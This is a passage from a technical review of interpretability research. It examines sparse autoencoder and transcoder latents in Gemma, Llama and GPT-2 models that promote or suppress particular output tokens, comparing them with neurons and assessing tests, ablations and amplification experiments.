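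For every latent they listed the 100 tokens with the highest logit weights and the 100 with the lowest. If at least 90 tokens on either list began with the same character, ignoring a leading space, they called it an alphabet latent. At layer 25, the last one, 114 latents passed. Of these, 21 were dense, and they made up a fifth of all the dense latents at that layer. Here are four of the examples:

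| Letters | Share of tokens on which the latent fires | Share of the 100 tokens that match |
|---|---|---|
| R | 16% | 98% |
| U | 11% | 93% |
| B, especially "br" | 0.6% | 91% |
| S, especially "sl" | 0.6% | 95% |

Several latents can affect tokens that start with the same letter. Some affect short tokens that share only the first letter, while others affect longer tokens that share the first two letters and fire much less often. Sun and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one broad latent into several narrower ones.

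Alphabet latents change the scores of possible next tokens, whereas the alphabet neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 fire when the current token is a particular letter or begins with it. An alphabet latent also fires far more often than its letter comes up. The U latent fires 11% of the time, but far fewer than 11% of English words begin with U. A latent that promotes U tokens might keep them available whenever they are at all plausible, and one that suppresses them might rule them out. The published examples don't distinguish between these two cases.

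The 90% rule covers only the extremes of a ranked vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. A latent could pass with a hundred tokens beginning with R at the top of its list while thousands more rank in the middle. An enrichment score for all R tokens would show whether the latent affects them as a group.

### Latents as sums of neurons

Neurons in the same model affect many of the same kinds of tokens as latents do, and for latents in an MLP there is a simple link between the two. Suppose a decoder vector $d$ is a weighted sum of neuron output vectors $w_j$:

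$$d = \sum_j c_j\, w_j$$

Multiplying by the unembedding is a linear operation, so

$$W_U\, d = \sum_j c_j\, W_U\, w_j$$

A latent's logit weights are a weighted sum of the neurons' logit weights. If several neurons each raise the logits of year tokens a little, the latent raises them a lot. If one of those neurons also raises the logits of bracket tokens and another lowers them, those effects partly cancel.

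To see how much this helps, imagine neurons that each raise the same 50 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 by 3. Their other logit weights are random, with a standard deviation of 1, and independent from one neuron to the next. In a sum of $k$ such neurons, the shared effect grows to $3k$, but the random part grows only to $\sqrt{k}$:

| Neurons in the sum | Shared effect | Random spread | Ratio | Excess kurtosis |
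|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 48 | 4 | 12 | 16 |

The shared set is nearly impossible to see in a single neuron, because more than 60 unrelated tokens would also lie above 3 by chance and the kurtosis is almost that of a bell curve. Summing four neurons is enough to separate the 50 tokens clearly from the rest. By contrast, mixing several token sets within one neuron hides each set. Summing works less well with real neurons, because their effects on unrelated tokens aren't independent. If all four also favour tokens with a leading space, that preference adds up just as the preference for years does.

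The sum is exact for the dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues, who decomposed the activations of an MLP's neurons, so each entry of a decoder vector is the coefficient $c_j$ of one neuron. The equation also holds for a dictionary trained on the MLP's output, but there it is informative only if a few neurons account for most of the decoder vector. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, whose output vectors have only 2,560 entries, so almost any vector can be written as a weighted sum of them in infinitely many ways.

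Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, describe a case where this is roughly so. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that reads the input of an MLP and predicts its output, instead of reproducing the vector it was given. They gave Gemma 3 4B the Russian word for "red" and a request to translate it. At layer 22, no neuron stood for red alone. Neuron 5039 fires on "red" but also on "transparent", neuron 7405 on many colours, and neuron 10102 on "red", "ted" and "teddy". The transcoder had two latents whose strongest activations were all on "red". The decoder vector of one is approximately

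$$0.68\,w_{5039} + 0.38\,w_{7405} + 0.15\,w_{10100} + 0.09\,w_{4137}$$

The cosine similarity between this sum and the actual decoder vector is 0.85, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. For the other latent, the similarity is 0.78 with four neurons and 0.58 with the best single neuron. This leaves 28% and 39% of the decoder vectors' squared lengths unexplained, and the unexplained parts have their own logit weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that the latents fire on a cleaner set of words than the neurons do, but they didn't test whether the latents' logit weights are also cleaner.

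### Signs and opposite pairs

In most sparse autoencoders, latent activations are zero or positive, so a latent with a high logit weight for "when" can raise that token's logit but can't lower it. This makes skew a more reliable sign of whether a latent promotes or suppresses tokens than it is for gated neurons, which can add or subtract the same output vector depending on the text.

A dictionary can still represent such a neuron by using two latents. If the neuron's activation is $a$ and its output vector is $w$, then

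$$a\,w = \max(a, 0)\,w + \max(-a, 0)\,(-w)$$

The first term is a latent with decoder vector $w$, and the second is a latent with decoder vector $-w$. They have the same kurtosis and opposite skew, so one would count as a prediction latent and the other as a suppression latent, even though both come from a single neuron. Any count of suppression latents may include some that come from splitting a neuron in this way.

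Dense latents very often form opposite pairs. Sun and colleagues measured this by comparing each latent with every other one and multiplying the cosine similarity of their encoder vectors by that of their decoder vectors. If both the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors point in opposite directions, each similarity is near −1 and the product is near +1. Near-duplicates would also have a product near +1, but Sun and colleagues found none. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens had a product above 0.9 with another latent. The pattern held in both GPT-2 and Gemma, and for two kinds of autoencoder.

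The two latents in each such pair point in opposite directions along one line in the residual stream. One latent's logit weights therefore suppress whatever the other's promote, by the same amount. Alphabet latents have a wide range of scores, so only some of them have an opposite. Neurons can form pairs too. Gurnee and colleagues found two neurons in the last layers of GPT-2 medium with a cosine similarity of −0.89. One makes the model less confident overall, and the other makes it more confident.

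### Matching latents with single neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski also made the most direct comparison of latents and neurons so far. They took 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and looked for latents that closely match one neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 on both the encoder and decoder sides. Because these models have gated neurons, they treated each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations.

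In the second half of each model, matched latents made up 4% to 31% of the dictionary. They fire much more often than other latents, so they made up a larger share of the latents active at any moment, from 14% to 59%, and more than half in seven of the 13. In one dictionary for Gemma 3 4B, a matched neuron typically had two latents, one for each sign, as the equation above suggests. A matched latent at layer 22 of that model fired only about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same texts.

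Many transcoder latents in late layers are largely equivalent to individual neurons, so what researchers know about prediction and suppression neurons should also apply to them. How much applies depends on how closely the latent matches the neuron. At a cosine similarity of 0.7, only about half of the decoder vector's squared length lies along the neuron's output vector. Because of the other half, the tokens the latent most promotes or suppresses could be quite different from the neuron's.

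The remaining latents are harder to interpret. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the same transcoder twice from different random weights, most of the latents that appeared both times matched neurons. They also compared how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in their input. The matched latents alone were as similar to the MLP as the whole transcoder was, at about 0.3, while the others reached only about 0.05. On this evidence, a latent with a coherent set of tokens but no matching neuron might be a product of the training run rather than something the model computes.

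That conclusion depends on the type of dictionary. The results on retraining come from TopK transcoders. With JumpReLU, which sets activations below a learned threshold to zero, about 67,000 latents reappeared in the second run, and only about 13,000 of them matched a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for the other reappearing latents.

Sparse autoencoder latents seem to match neurons less closely than transcoder latents do. In a small check on the MLP output of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski had to lower the cutoff to 0.5, at which 4.4% of latents matched a neuron and accounted for 19% of activations. The matched latents were again more likely to reappear in a second run (83%, compared with 1.2% of the others). *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested how well latents recover known vectors in a model built so that each MLP output is a sum of a few of them. The average cosine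 similarity between a true vector and the nearest latent was 53% higher for a transcoder than for an autoencoder. Since cosine similarity can't exceed 1, the autoencoder's average must have been below 0.66, even in a model designed to be easy to decompose.

### Latents in the residual stream

None of these comparisons covers residual stream dictionaries, the kind used by Bloom and Lin and by Sun and colleagues. The stream adds up the outputs of all earlier blocks, so a residual stream latent can combine the current token's own vector, neurons from many layers, and the output of attention heads, which can also suppress tokens. Latent 18206 in GPT-2 small may mostly reflect the current token's vector. It promotes girls' names, but it fires most strongly on names that the model has just read, especially the second half of a name split into two tokens, such as "Car" and "ole". GPT-2 uses the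 same matrix for reading and predicting tokens, so the latent may represent the name in the text and have little to do with predicting the next token.

A neuron writes to the residual stream at only one layer, but what it writes stays there through later layers unless a later block cancels it. Researchers train a separate autoencoder for each layer, and each one can learn its own latent for the same direction. Adding up the "-ing" latents in all of a model's autoencoders could therefore count the same information many times.

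Sun and colleagues' results fit this picture, at least for dense latents. They compared the spaces spanned by the latents that fire on more than 20% of tokens at each layer of Gemma 2 2B. From layer 10 to layer 22 these spaces largely overlapped, so the dictionaries contained much the same directions. In the last few layers the space changed sharply, as the dense alphabet latents appeared. Random samples of 100 rarer latents showed almost no overlap between layers, but this is weak evidence that rarer latents don't recur, because two samples of 100 from 16,000 would share fewer than one latent on average even if both layers had identical dictionaries.

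No study seems to have matched the decoder vectors of residual stream latents with the output vectors of neurons one by one. The closest work is by Avrahamy and colleagues, who compared such latents with their own method of splitting neurons into token sets. For each neuron, they picked the latents whose encoder vectors aligned best with its gate vector, then tested whether text matching a latent's description activated the neuron more than other text did. It did for 33% to 49% of the latents, depending on the model and layer, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline and 46% to 71% for their own method. So residual stream latents are somewhat related to individual neurons, but the test measured what activates a neuron, not which tokens it promotes.

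## How common are these latents at each depth?

Counting the output latents in each layer requires a test that a program can apply to hundreds of thousands of latents. Liu and Deng devised one that uses only the weights of the model and the dictionary, and applied it to every layer of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

### Two rankings and three tests

The method ranks the whole vocabulary twice for each latent. If $h_i$ is the latent's encoder vector and $d_i$ its decoder vector, the two sets of scores are

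$$W_E\,h_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(d_i)$$

$W_E$ is the embedding matrix, which holds each token's starting vector. A token ranks high in the first ranking if its starting vector points in the direction that switches the latent on, so the top tokens are a guess at which input tokens the latent detects. The second ranking uses the latent's logit weights, and its top tokens are the output tokens the latent directly promotes.

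A latent passes on the input or output side if the top of that ranking passes three tests. Liu and Deng chose the tests from 23 candidates because they were only moderately correlated.

The first is spelling similarity among the top ten tokens. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity, which is 0.8 for "hair" and "hairs" and 0 for "red" and "blue". The test averages this similarity over all pairs of the ten tokens.

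The second test is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of the same ten tokens, which shows whether the model represents them as related. The third applies a softmax to the top 100 scores and computes the entropy. The entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) if all the tokens are equally probable, so a low value means that the latent's effect is concentrated on very few tokens.

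None of the three statistics has a natural break between good and bad values. Liu and Deng therefore set each output cutoff at the median of one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, then used the same cutoffs at every other layer:

| Model | Layer used for the cutoffs | Minimum spelling similarity | Minimum embedding similarity | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 16 of 26 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
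| Gemma-2-9B | 27 of 42 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 of 32 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 2.91 |

The cutoff for each test is the median of one chosen layer, so at most half the latents in that layer can pass all three. The pass rate at any other layer is the share of its latents that beat those medians on every test. Pass rates are good for comparing layers within one model, but the cutoffs differ too much between models to compare Gemma's rates with Llama's.

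### Two different patterns

In Llama, the share of latents that pass on the output side starts near zero and climbs steadily to over 50% at the last layer, averaging 20.8%. The share that pass on the input side is very high in the first layers, falls quickly, and is negligible after the first third of the model. The two curves cross around layer 11, where both are below 1%. So Llama has early latents that detect particular tokens and late latents that promote them, with hardly any of either kind detectable by these tests in between. Prediction neurons also become common only from about the middle of a model onwards.

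Gemma's output pass rate instead starts high in the first layers, falls towards the middle and rises again at the end. It averages 24.0% in the 2B model and 25.6% in the 9B model. The input pass rate follows nearly the same pattern, averaging 24.7% and 25.2% respectively.

Gemma, like GPT-2, ties its embedding to its unembedding, which means it uses one matrix for both. This is a more likely explanation for the left arm of the U than that many latents in Gemma's first layers promote next tokens, before most of the model has run.

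### Why early latents pass an output test in Gemma

Suppose an early latent detects that the current token is "hair". It is likely to write something close to that token's starting vector, so let its decoder vector be $d = c\,w_{\text{hair}}$, where $w_v$ is the row of $W_E$ for token $v$ and $c$ is a positive constant. In a tied model the unembedding has the same rows, so the logit weight of token $v$ is

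$$w_v \cdot d = c\,(w_v \cdot w_{\text{hair}})$$

This is normally largest for "hair" itself, followed by tokens with similar vectors, such as "Hair" and "hairs". The latent passes all three tests, although it only records that the current token is "hair". Language models rarely output the same word twice in a row, so the latent probably doesn't serve to predict "hair" again.

In an untied model, the logit weight is $c\,(u_v \cdot w_{\text{hair}})$, where $u_v$ is a row of a separate unembedding. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) found that the average cosine similarity between a token's embedding and unembedding vectors was 0.012 in an untied version of OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B, so the two vectors are practically unrelated. "Hair" would get no special score, and the latent would fail the output test. Llama-3.1-8B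 is also untied, so a latent that only detects a token doesn't pass the output test as one that promotes it.

Results from Arad and colleagues support this reading of Gemma's left arm. They describe a latent at layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model whose top five tokens by logit weight are all spellings of "primary". The latent also fires on those tokens, and amplifying it hardly changed their probability. When they amplified it very strongly, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". In both Gemma 2 models they studied, latents in the first half of the layers typically had almost none of the effect that their logit weights predict.

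Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for single-token latents, which fire on only one word and its variants. In GPT-2 small, 91% of these were in the first layer. For 89% of single-token latents, the token with the highest logit weight was also the one that activated them most, compared with 12% of other latents. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports a similar pattern for the logit lens on the whole residual stream of BLOOM and OPT-125M, where the top token is often the input token in more than half the layers.

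Avrahamy and colleagues treated vocabulary projections of weights as valid at layer 4 of Gemma-2-2B because its embedding and unembedding matrices are tied, but used only layers 18 and 22 in Llama. The projection at layer 4 can correctly show which tokens a direction is about, but that doesn't mean the direction makes those tokens more likely to come next.

The late-layer rise in Gemma's U-shaped curve is less of a problem. Lopardo and colleagues found that tied matrices resemble the unembedding matrices of similar untied models more than the embedding matrices, so a tied matrix seems to work mainly as an unembedding. Also, few layers remain after a late latent that could use its output differently.

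The models differ in more than tying. The Llama dictionaries have 32,768 latents per layer, twice as many as those for Gemma-2-9B, and were trained with a different method. The algebra explains why tying should produce a left arm, but a direct test would need dictionaries trained the same way on tied and untied versions of one model. OLMo-1B exists in both versions, though they were trained on somewhat different data.

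### Do the cutoffs matter?

Liu and Deng repeated the count with stricter and looser cutoffs. At the 25th percentile, a latent only has to beat the bottom quarter of the chosen layer on each test, and at the 75th it has to be in the top quarter. These are the average output pass rates across all layers:

| Percentile for the cutoffs | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 50.4% | 50.5% | 33.4% |
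| 40th | 32.3% | 33.7% | 25.8% |
| 50th (the main result) | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| 60th | 17.9% | 18.9% | 15.4% |
| 75th | 9.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% |

The layers stay in nearly the same order across this whole range, and the rank correlation between their pass rates and those of the main result never falls below 0.95. But the pass rates themselves change about fivefold, so the shape of the curve is more reliable than the figure of "about a quarter of latents", which mostly results from choosing the median.

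### Agreement with a language model

The statistics could pick out token lists that look tidy but mean nothing. To check this, Liu and Deng showed Llama-3-70B-Instruct the top five tokens of each latent and asked whether the tokens expressed one coherent meaning. From each of eight layers, for each model and each side, they used 1,000 latents that passed all three tests and 1,000 that failed all three. They did not tell Llama which latents had passed.

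On the output side, the judge agreed with the tests about 91% of the time. Guessing would give 50% agreement, since half the latents had passed. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives $(0.91 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.82$. The average kappa over both sides and all three models was 0.83.

That is high, but the comparison was easy because it left out the latents that pass one or two tests, which a cutoff is most likely to misclassify. The tests also miss some coherent token sets. Among the latents that failed every test, the judge found a coherent meaning in 9% of those in Gemma-2-2B, 14% in Gemma-2-9B and 7.5% in Llama.

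### Ablations

A latent with a coherent list of tokens may not affect those tokens when the model runs. Liu and Deng therefore set latents that passed the output tests to zero, both in the Gemma-2-9B experiment described earlier and at eight layers of Llama. They paired each one with a latent from the same layer that failed all three tests, had a decoder vector of nearly the same length, and fired at the same position in the same text. They then compared how much zeroing each latent changed the logit of the passing latent's top token.

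The passing latent changed it more than the comparison latent did in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. In Llama, the median change for passing latents grew from 1.2 at layer 16 to 4.6 at layer 30, while the median for comparison latents stayed at about 0.1.

This comparison favours the passing latents in two ways. First, the measured token was always the passing latent's own top token, which the comparison latent had no particular reason to affect. Measuring the change in the whole next-token distribution avoids that problem, and the passing latents still had a much larger effect, with a median KL divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) of 0.02 to 0.38, against 0.005 or less for the comparison latents. Second, each passing latent was tested on the text that activates it most, while the comparison latent only had to be active there. The decoder vectors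 were matched in length, but the amount removed from the residual stream also depends on the activation, so some of the gap may come from passing latents firing more strongly.

We also can't tell from the ablations whether Gemma's early latents are output latents, because the results give the size of each logit change but not its direction. Removing a passing latent at layer 5 of Gemma-2-9B changed its top token's logit by a median of 1.4, compared with 0.8 at layer 20. If the early latent encodes the current token, removing it makes that information unavailable to every later layer, which could raise or lower the logit.

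Cho and colleagues did record the direction for latents whose decoder vectors point clearly towards one token's embedding. In Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries from the same collection, removing such a latent lowered the token's logit by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the model and 0.26 in the last quarter. These numbers are so much smaller partly because they are averaged over all the places where a latent fires. The early latents promote their tokens very little, as we would expect if they mostly represent the input.

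### What the tests miss

The spelling test favours latents whose tokens are variants of one word, but sets of differently spelled words can still pass because the cutoffs are low. At layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, one latent that passes promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen", and another promotes "positive", "favorable" and "triumphant". The colours "red", "blue", "green" and "yellow" have an average spelling similarity of 0.16, which is near the cutoffs. If each token began with a space, the average would rise to 0.29, even though the meanings would not change. Translations in different scripts don't get a similar increase, since they usually share no characters.

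In Gemma, the entropy test is much stricter. If two tokens have equal scores far above all the others, the entropy is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which is over the cutoff in both Gemma models. To pass, a latent needs one token that scores clearly higher than the second. A latent that promoted fifty different year tokens equally would have an entropy of at least 3.9 and would fail in Llama as well.

The entropy test can exclude prediction latents with good token sets because normalising the decoder vector makes the scores very large. The top ten tokens of the "freezer" latent have scores from 75.6 down to 65.0. The tenth score is only 14% lower than the first, but after the softmax its probability is nearly 40,000 times smaller. In real text, the latent's contribution depends on how strongly it fires, so the difference could be much smaller. The test therefore measures the first token's lead at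 an artificial scale.

Partition latents probably fail all three tests. A latent that raises every token with a leading space affects tens of thousands of tokens by similar amounts, so the top ten may have nothing else in common. The pass rate is therefore best understood as the share of latents that promote one word and its close relatives. The share of all output latents could be considerably higher in late layers.

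### How many latents are output latents?

Other definitions give very different numbers. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and scored each by how much amplifying it raised the probability of its top tokens. About 40% scored above 0.01, a low threshold. Most of these are probably in the second half of the models, since scores in the first half were typically close to zero. An advantage of this score is that it measures an effect on the output, but it too considers only promoted tokens.

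Cho and colleagues used a much stricter definition based on what activates a latent. A latent's second-strongest activation had to be at least 30% below its strongest, and at least 60% of its top 20 activating tokens had to be the same complete word. Only 364 of the 294,912 latents in GPT-2 small qualified, or 0.12%. The count depended heavily on the complete-word rule, and dropping it raised the total to 4,227. These are mostly latents that detect a token in the first layer, so the count is weak evidence of how common output latents are.

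Even with a fixed definition, the share depends on dictionary size. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that latents matching single neurons made up 3.6% of the dictionary in the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and 17.7% in the one with 27 billion. They attribute the increase to the larger models having more neurons while the dictionaries stayed the same size.

Such shares, including Liu and Deng's, also count every latent once, however rarely it fires. Attribution graphs are diagrams of the latents behind a particular prediction. In the last third of the layers, neuron-matching latents made up at least 40% of the nodes in these graphs for all but one of the transcoders tested. If output latents also fire more often than average, they would make up a larger share of the active latents in late layers than their pass rate suggests.

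### Suppression latents

All of these estimates leave out suppression because they use only the top of the ranking. They would not count a latent that strongly lowers a coherent set of tokens but raises no particular tokens. There seems to be no published count of suppression latents by layer.

The closest available figure comes from Sun and colleagues, who found that alphabet latents make up 0.7% of the dictionary at the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. Their count combines latents that promote a letter with those that suppress one. It doesn't show a trend across layers, though they note that alphabet latents fire on more than a tenth of tokens only at the final layer.

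Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons at the very end of GPT-2, so the last few layers would be the obvious place to look for suppression latents. Applying the two similarity tests to the ten lowest-scoring tokens, and the entropy test to the lowest 100 scores with their signs reversed, would give a first estimate of how many there are without running the model. This would also count the suppressing half of every opposite pair.

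## What happens when such a latent is removed or amplified?

Logit weights amount to a prediction. If a latent with decoder vector $d$ is active at value $z$, and nothing later in the model reacts to it, then removing it should change the logit of token $v$ by about

$$-\frac{z}{s}\,(W_U\,d)_v$$

where $s$ is the scale of the final normalisation. Researchers test this with two kinds of intervention. In an ablation, they subtract $z\,d$ from the residual stream and let the rest of the model run. In amplification, or steering, they add a multiple of $d$ instead. Both measure the total effect, which can differ from what the logit weights predict.

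### Early ablations

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) contains some of the earliest evidence. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues removed a latent that fires almost only on apostrophes from a small Pythia model. The logit that fell most was that of "s", the token that comes next in words such as "let's". About 12,000 other logits also fell, though most probably fell very little. Other latents fired on the apostrophes in phrases like "they'll" and "won't", so these latents are distinguished by the token that usually follows the apostrophe.

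A year later, a team at OpenAI measured how many tokens an ablation affects. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed single latents at layer 8 of GPT-2 small and recorded the change $\Delta_j$ in every logit, at the same position and later ones, 16 positions in all. They subtracted the median change at each position and then computed

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j |\Delta_j|\right)^2}{\sum_j \Delta_j^2}$$

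If $m$ logits change by the same amount and the others stay fixed, $N_{\text{eff}}$ equals $m$. It was 10% to 14% of all the logits for latents and 60% for single coordinates of the residual stream, which is close to the 64% that random changes would give.

Ten per cent of GPT-2's vocabulary is about 5,000 tokens, but a latent that promotes one word and its variants could still score that high, because the measure is very sensitive to small background changes. If 50 logits change by 75 and another 50,000 change at random with a standard deviation of 1, the result is about 11.5%, even though 50 tokens clearly change far more than the rest. The measure can also be low when the effect isn't limited to a few tokens. A latent that changed every logit at random, but at only one of the 16 positions, would score 4%. So latents have much more concentrated effects than coordinates do, but the figure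 doesn't show that the affected tokens form a small set, or that they are the ones with high logit weights.

### Removing latents tied to one token

Cho and colleagues ran ablations on a much larger scale and recorded whether each one raised or lowered a particular token's logit. They used six models and three families of dictionaries. The first family was Gemma Scope together with a similar set for GPT-2 small, the second was Llama Scope, and the third was a set of BatchTopK dictionaries, which keep the strongest activations across a batch of tokens instead of a fixed number for each token.

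They had found almost no single-token latents in Llama Scope when they counted them from activating text, so they selected latents for the ablations by decoder vector. They compared each decoder vector with every row of the model's input embedding and took the token with the highest cosine similarity as the latent's target. A latent qualified if that similarity was above 0.2 and if the gap between it and the second-highest similarity, divided by the highest, was in the top 1% for the layer.

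They then ran 4,096 passages of web text through the model, removed each latent wherever it fired, and averaged the change in its target token's logit. For comparison, they removed random latents from the same dictionary that fire about as strongly, and measured the change in the same token's logit. They counted a layer as significant if removing the selected latents lowered the target's logit more than removing the comparison latents did, after correcting for the number of layers tested.

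That was the case in 178 of 208 layers. This total excludes GPT-2 small, because Cho and colleagues tested only one of its layers. It includes a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters, in which 28 of 32 layers were significant. The table shows the other models. Its last two columns give the average change in the target's logit in the first and last quarters of each model's layers (for Gemma-2-9B and Llama, an average of the layer averages).

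| Model | Dictionary | Significant layers | First quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.02 | −0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.006 | −0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.06 | −0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.07 | −0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | −0.76 | −0.32 |

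The changes in these tests have a consistent direction, but most are tiny. The median change across all the selected latents in Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope was −0.0024, which lowers the target's odds relative to any other token by about 0.24%. The averages are much larger than the medians because a minority of latents have strong effects. The comparison with random latents was also a fairly weak test, since a random latent would not be expected to affect the target token in particular. Cho and colleagues therefore added a stricter comparison at nine layers, using the unselected latents whose decoder vectors were closest to the target's embedding. The selected latents still had the larger effect at eight of the nine layers. At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, for example, the average change was −0.48 for the selected latents and −0.04 for the others.

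In Cho and colleagues' experiments, late ablations do more damage to the target's logit than early ones in three Gemma models, but less in Llama. They report that late ablations do 13 to 30 times more damage, but the table shows that this range comes from Gemma-2-2B alone. The ratio is about 6 in Gemma-2-9B and 3 to 4 in Gemma-3-1B.

The selection method probably explains part of Llama's reversal. Gemma's embedding and unembedding are tied, so the token that a decoder vector matches is usually also the one with the highest logit weight. Llama's are not, so its selected latents record a token but don't necessarily promote it. The method found 328 such latents at layer 1 and only one at the last layer, where more than half of all latents pass the output tests of Liu and Deng. Llama's results are therefore weak evidence about late latents that promote tokens.

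Cho and colleagues' removal experiments may not show that the early latents support their targets specifically. They measured the target's raw logit, without subtracting a mean or median, so a latent whose removal lowered every logit would appear to support its target. At layer 1 of Llama, removing the selected latents lowered the target's logit by 1.9 on average, but removing the nearest unselected latents lowered it by 1.3, even though the unselected latents' decoder vectors were far less similar to the target's embedding.

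Ablating early latents instead disturbs the layers that follow. Cho and colleagues applied the logit lens to every later layer and added up how much the reading for the target token changed. In the two smaller Gemma models, the total was 4 to 16 times larger for early latents than for late ones. Some of this difference arises because early latents have more layers after them. In a model with 26 layers, a layer in the first quarter is followed by about 22 others on average, and one in the last quarter by two or three. If the total is a plain sum, the change per later layer could be about the same for early and late latents. The result still fits the idea that later layers use an early latent as input, while a late latent acts mostly on the logits directly.

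### The same token in different dictionaries

A latent is a unit of a dictionary, not of the model, and its ablation depends on how the dictionary divides up the residual stream. Suppose the stream contains a component $c\,u$ that raises the logit of "al". One dictionary might represent it with a single latent, whose ablation removes all of it. Another might use two latents with the same direction $u$, each active at $c/2$. Then

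$$c\,u = \tfrac{c}{2}\,u + \tfrac{c}{2}\,u$$

and removing either latent has about half the effect. The model is the same in both cases.

Cho and colleagues found differences of this kind. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope and the BatchTopK dictionary each have a latent whose target is "al", and both fire on text related to "et al." Removing the Gemma Scope latent lowered the logit of "al" by 0.38 on average, while removing the BatchTopK latent lowered it by 2.72. If the other logits stayed the same, the odds of "al" would fall by a factor of about 1.5 for the Gemma Scope latent and 15 for the BatchTopK latent. However, each average covers all the places where the latent fires, and the two latents may not fire in exactly the same places. An automatic description of the Gemma Scope latent is "the word et", which could include French text where "al" is unlikely to come next.

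Across 627 pairs of latents with the same target at the same layer of the same model, removing the BatchTopK latent changed the target's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for the Gemma Scope latent. Most of that gap came from layers 0 to 18, where the averages were 324 and 112, and it narrowed in late layers. The two dictionaries agreed on how many later layers an ablation disturbed for 93% of pairs whose targets were words from code and mathematics, but for only 29% of pairs whose targets were function words, perhaps because such common words can be spread over several latents in many ways.

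The result can depend on how many latents a dictionary allows to be active at once. In TopK dictionaries of equal size for layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, the average damage fell from 0.15 with a limit of 25 active latents to 0.04 with a limit of 100. We would expect this if more active latents share the same work. JumpReLU dictionaries showed no such trend.

The largest difference between families is in what Cho and colleagues call recovery, and it is harder to interpret. Recovery is how often a target token kept roughly its old rank after an ablation, according to the logit lens at the same layer. It was 96% to 98% for Llama Scope and 62% to 71% for Gemma Scope on the Gemma 2 models. Cho and colleagues conclude that Llama Scope latents are redundant because other latents carry the same information. But they tested Llama Scope only on models with untied embedding and unembedding matrices, where a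 decoder vector that matches the target's embedding has little effect on the target's logit-lens score. Removing such a latent would barely change the rank, whether or not other latents carried the same information. Untied matrices can't fully explain high recovery, though, since Gemma-3-1B with Gemma Scope also reached 91%.

A statement like "this latent supplies 0.38 of the logit of 'al'" holds only for one latent in one dictionary. Measuring how much the model relies on the latent's direction would require repeating the ablation with other dictionaries or removing every latent that contributes to it.

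### Input and output scores

Ablating a latent can only remove what it contributes to a given text, while amplifying it can reveal what it does on a text where it is normally inactive. Arad and colleagues used amplification to separate latents that mainly reflect the input from latents that mainly change the output.

Both of their scores start from $L$, the 20 tokens with the highest logit weights. For the input score, they collect up to 100 sentences in which the latent fires strongly and take the most activating token from each. If $T$ is the set of those tokens, then

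$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap L|}{|T|}$$

A score of 1 means that every token that strongly activates the latent is also among its top tokens by logit weight.

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the latent's activation from $z$ to $z + c\,a_{\max}$, where $a_{\max}$ is the activation of the most active latent and $c$ is 10. They then find the token in $L$ with the best rank among the model's predictions. With $r$ for its rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, they compute

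$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}$$

Gemma 2's vocabulary is so large that even a token ranked 1,000th has a first factor above 0.99, and $P_{\text{before}}$ is normally close to zero because the prompt is neutral. The output score is therefore very nearly the probability of the latent's highest-ranked token after amplification. This favours latents with one dominant token. If a latent raised all 20 of its tokens to a probability of 5% each, the model would always write one of them, but the score would be only 0.05.

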